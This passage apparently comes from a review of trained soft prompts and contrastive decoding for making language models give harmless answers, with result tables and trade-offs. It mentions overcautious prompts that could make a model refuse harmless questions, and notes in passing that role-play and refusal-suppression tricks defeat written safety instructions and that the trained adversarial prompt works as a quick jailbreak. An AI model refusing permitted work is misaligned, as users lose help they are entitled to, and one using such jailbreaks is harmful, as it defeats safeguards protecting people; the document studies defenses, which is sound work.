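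| Model | Written safety instruction | Written prompts, contrasted | Trained prompts, contrasted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bloom 7B | 41.6% | 56.2% | 75.6% |
| Llama 2 7B, uncensored | 50.4% | 84.4% | 92.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, uncensored | 72.0% | 85.6% | 98.6% |
| Guanaco 7B | 72.6% | 83.0% | 92.2% |
| Guanaco 13B | 78.6% | 88.6% | 94.0% |
| Vicuna 13B | 92.2% | 97.2% | 97.2% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 92.4% | 96.0% | 97.2% |
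| Average | 71.4% | 84.4% | 92.4% |

On average, the contrast adds 13 points and training the prompts adds another 8. Nearly all of this gain is on models with little or no safety training. On Vicuna, training the prompts adds nothing beyond the contrast. Zhang and colleagues also tried Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct, whose developers had trained them thoroughly to refuse. With the written instruction alone, these models gave harmless answers to 98 to 100% of the requests, so the method could add at most two points.

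Trained prompts have more room to improve on a safety instruction when the request is designed to trick the model. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested Mistral 7B Instruct with two known tricks in *Adversarial Contrastive Decoding*, an earlier version of the same work. When the request was framed as a role-play, 21% of answers were harmless with the safety instruction and 75% with the trained prompts. When the request forbade the usual phrases of refusal, the figures were 44% and 96%.

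Training takes less than three minutes per model on one graphics card, but the model then has to process two inputs for every answer, which roughly doubles the computation. The effect on ordinary answers seems small. On three models, the share of answers that ChatGPT preferred to those of an older OpenAI model stayed at 83%, rose from 88% to 89%, and fell from 92% to 85%. With 100 requests per test, even the last change could be chance. Neither of the two general tests focuses on harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer, which an overcautious prompt could cause the model to refuse. A garbled answer also counts as harmless, and Bloom, the weakest model, wasn't among the three whose ordinary answers were compared.

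The results don't show how much the unlikelihood loss contributes, because the team reports no test without it. They do show how easily the same technique works in reverse. In a variant that subtracted the adversarial prompt's logits from those of the model with no prompt, only 15 to 19% of the answers from the uncensored Llama 2 were harmless. The team also describes the adversarial prompt as a jailbreak in its own right, so anyone with the weights could train one in minutes.

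### Where a trained prompt or a bias still makes sense

These methods are most useful for models that don't follow instructions, or do so unreliably. Such models include small ones that run on cheap hardware and open ones that have lost some of their safety training through later fine-tuning, which Zhang and colleagues give as a reason for their work. Trained prompts are also small and easy to swap.

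Steering on the logits or probabilities also lets a developer adjust the strength numerically. When Niu and colleagues raised α from 1 to 9 on Llama 2 7B, the average worst toxicity score fell from 0.290 to 0.233 and perplexity rose from 19.9 to 23.9, so a developer can choose a point in between. A written request can be adjusted only in vaguer ways, such as by adding the word "very".

However, a trained prompt works with only one model and usually controls only one attribute. The vectors in a DisCup prompt for GPT-2 large are too short for Llama 2 7B, so the prompt must be retrained for the new model, whereas an English instruction can be reused. DisCup and BOLT also depend on a classifier, so its mistakes about dialect and minorities affect their results. Instructing a model requires no separate classifier, although the model itself learned from human judgements that have their own faults.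 People who use a commercial model through a text-only service can't apply either method.

There appears to be no published test of DisCup or BOLT on a current instruction-following model. The closest evidence comes from similar methods. For DisCup, it is adversarial contrastive decoding, where trained prompts can beat a written instruction on the same model when that model's safety training is weak. For BOLT, it is Lin and Zhang's slow gradient-guided search with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.
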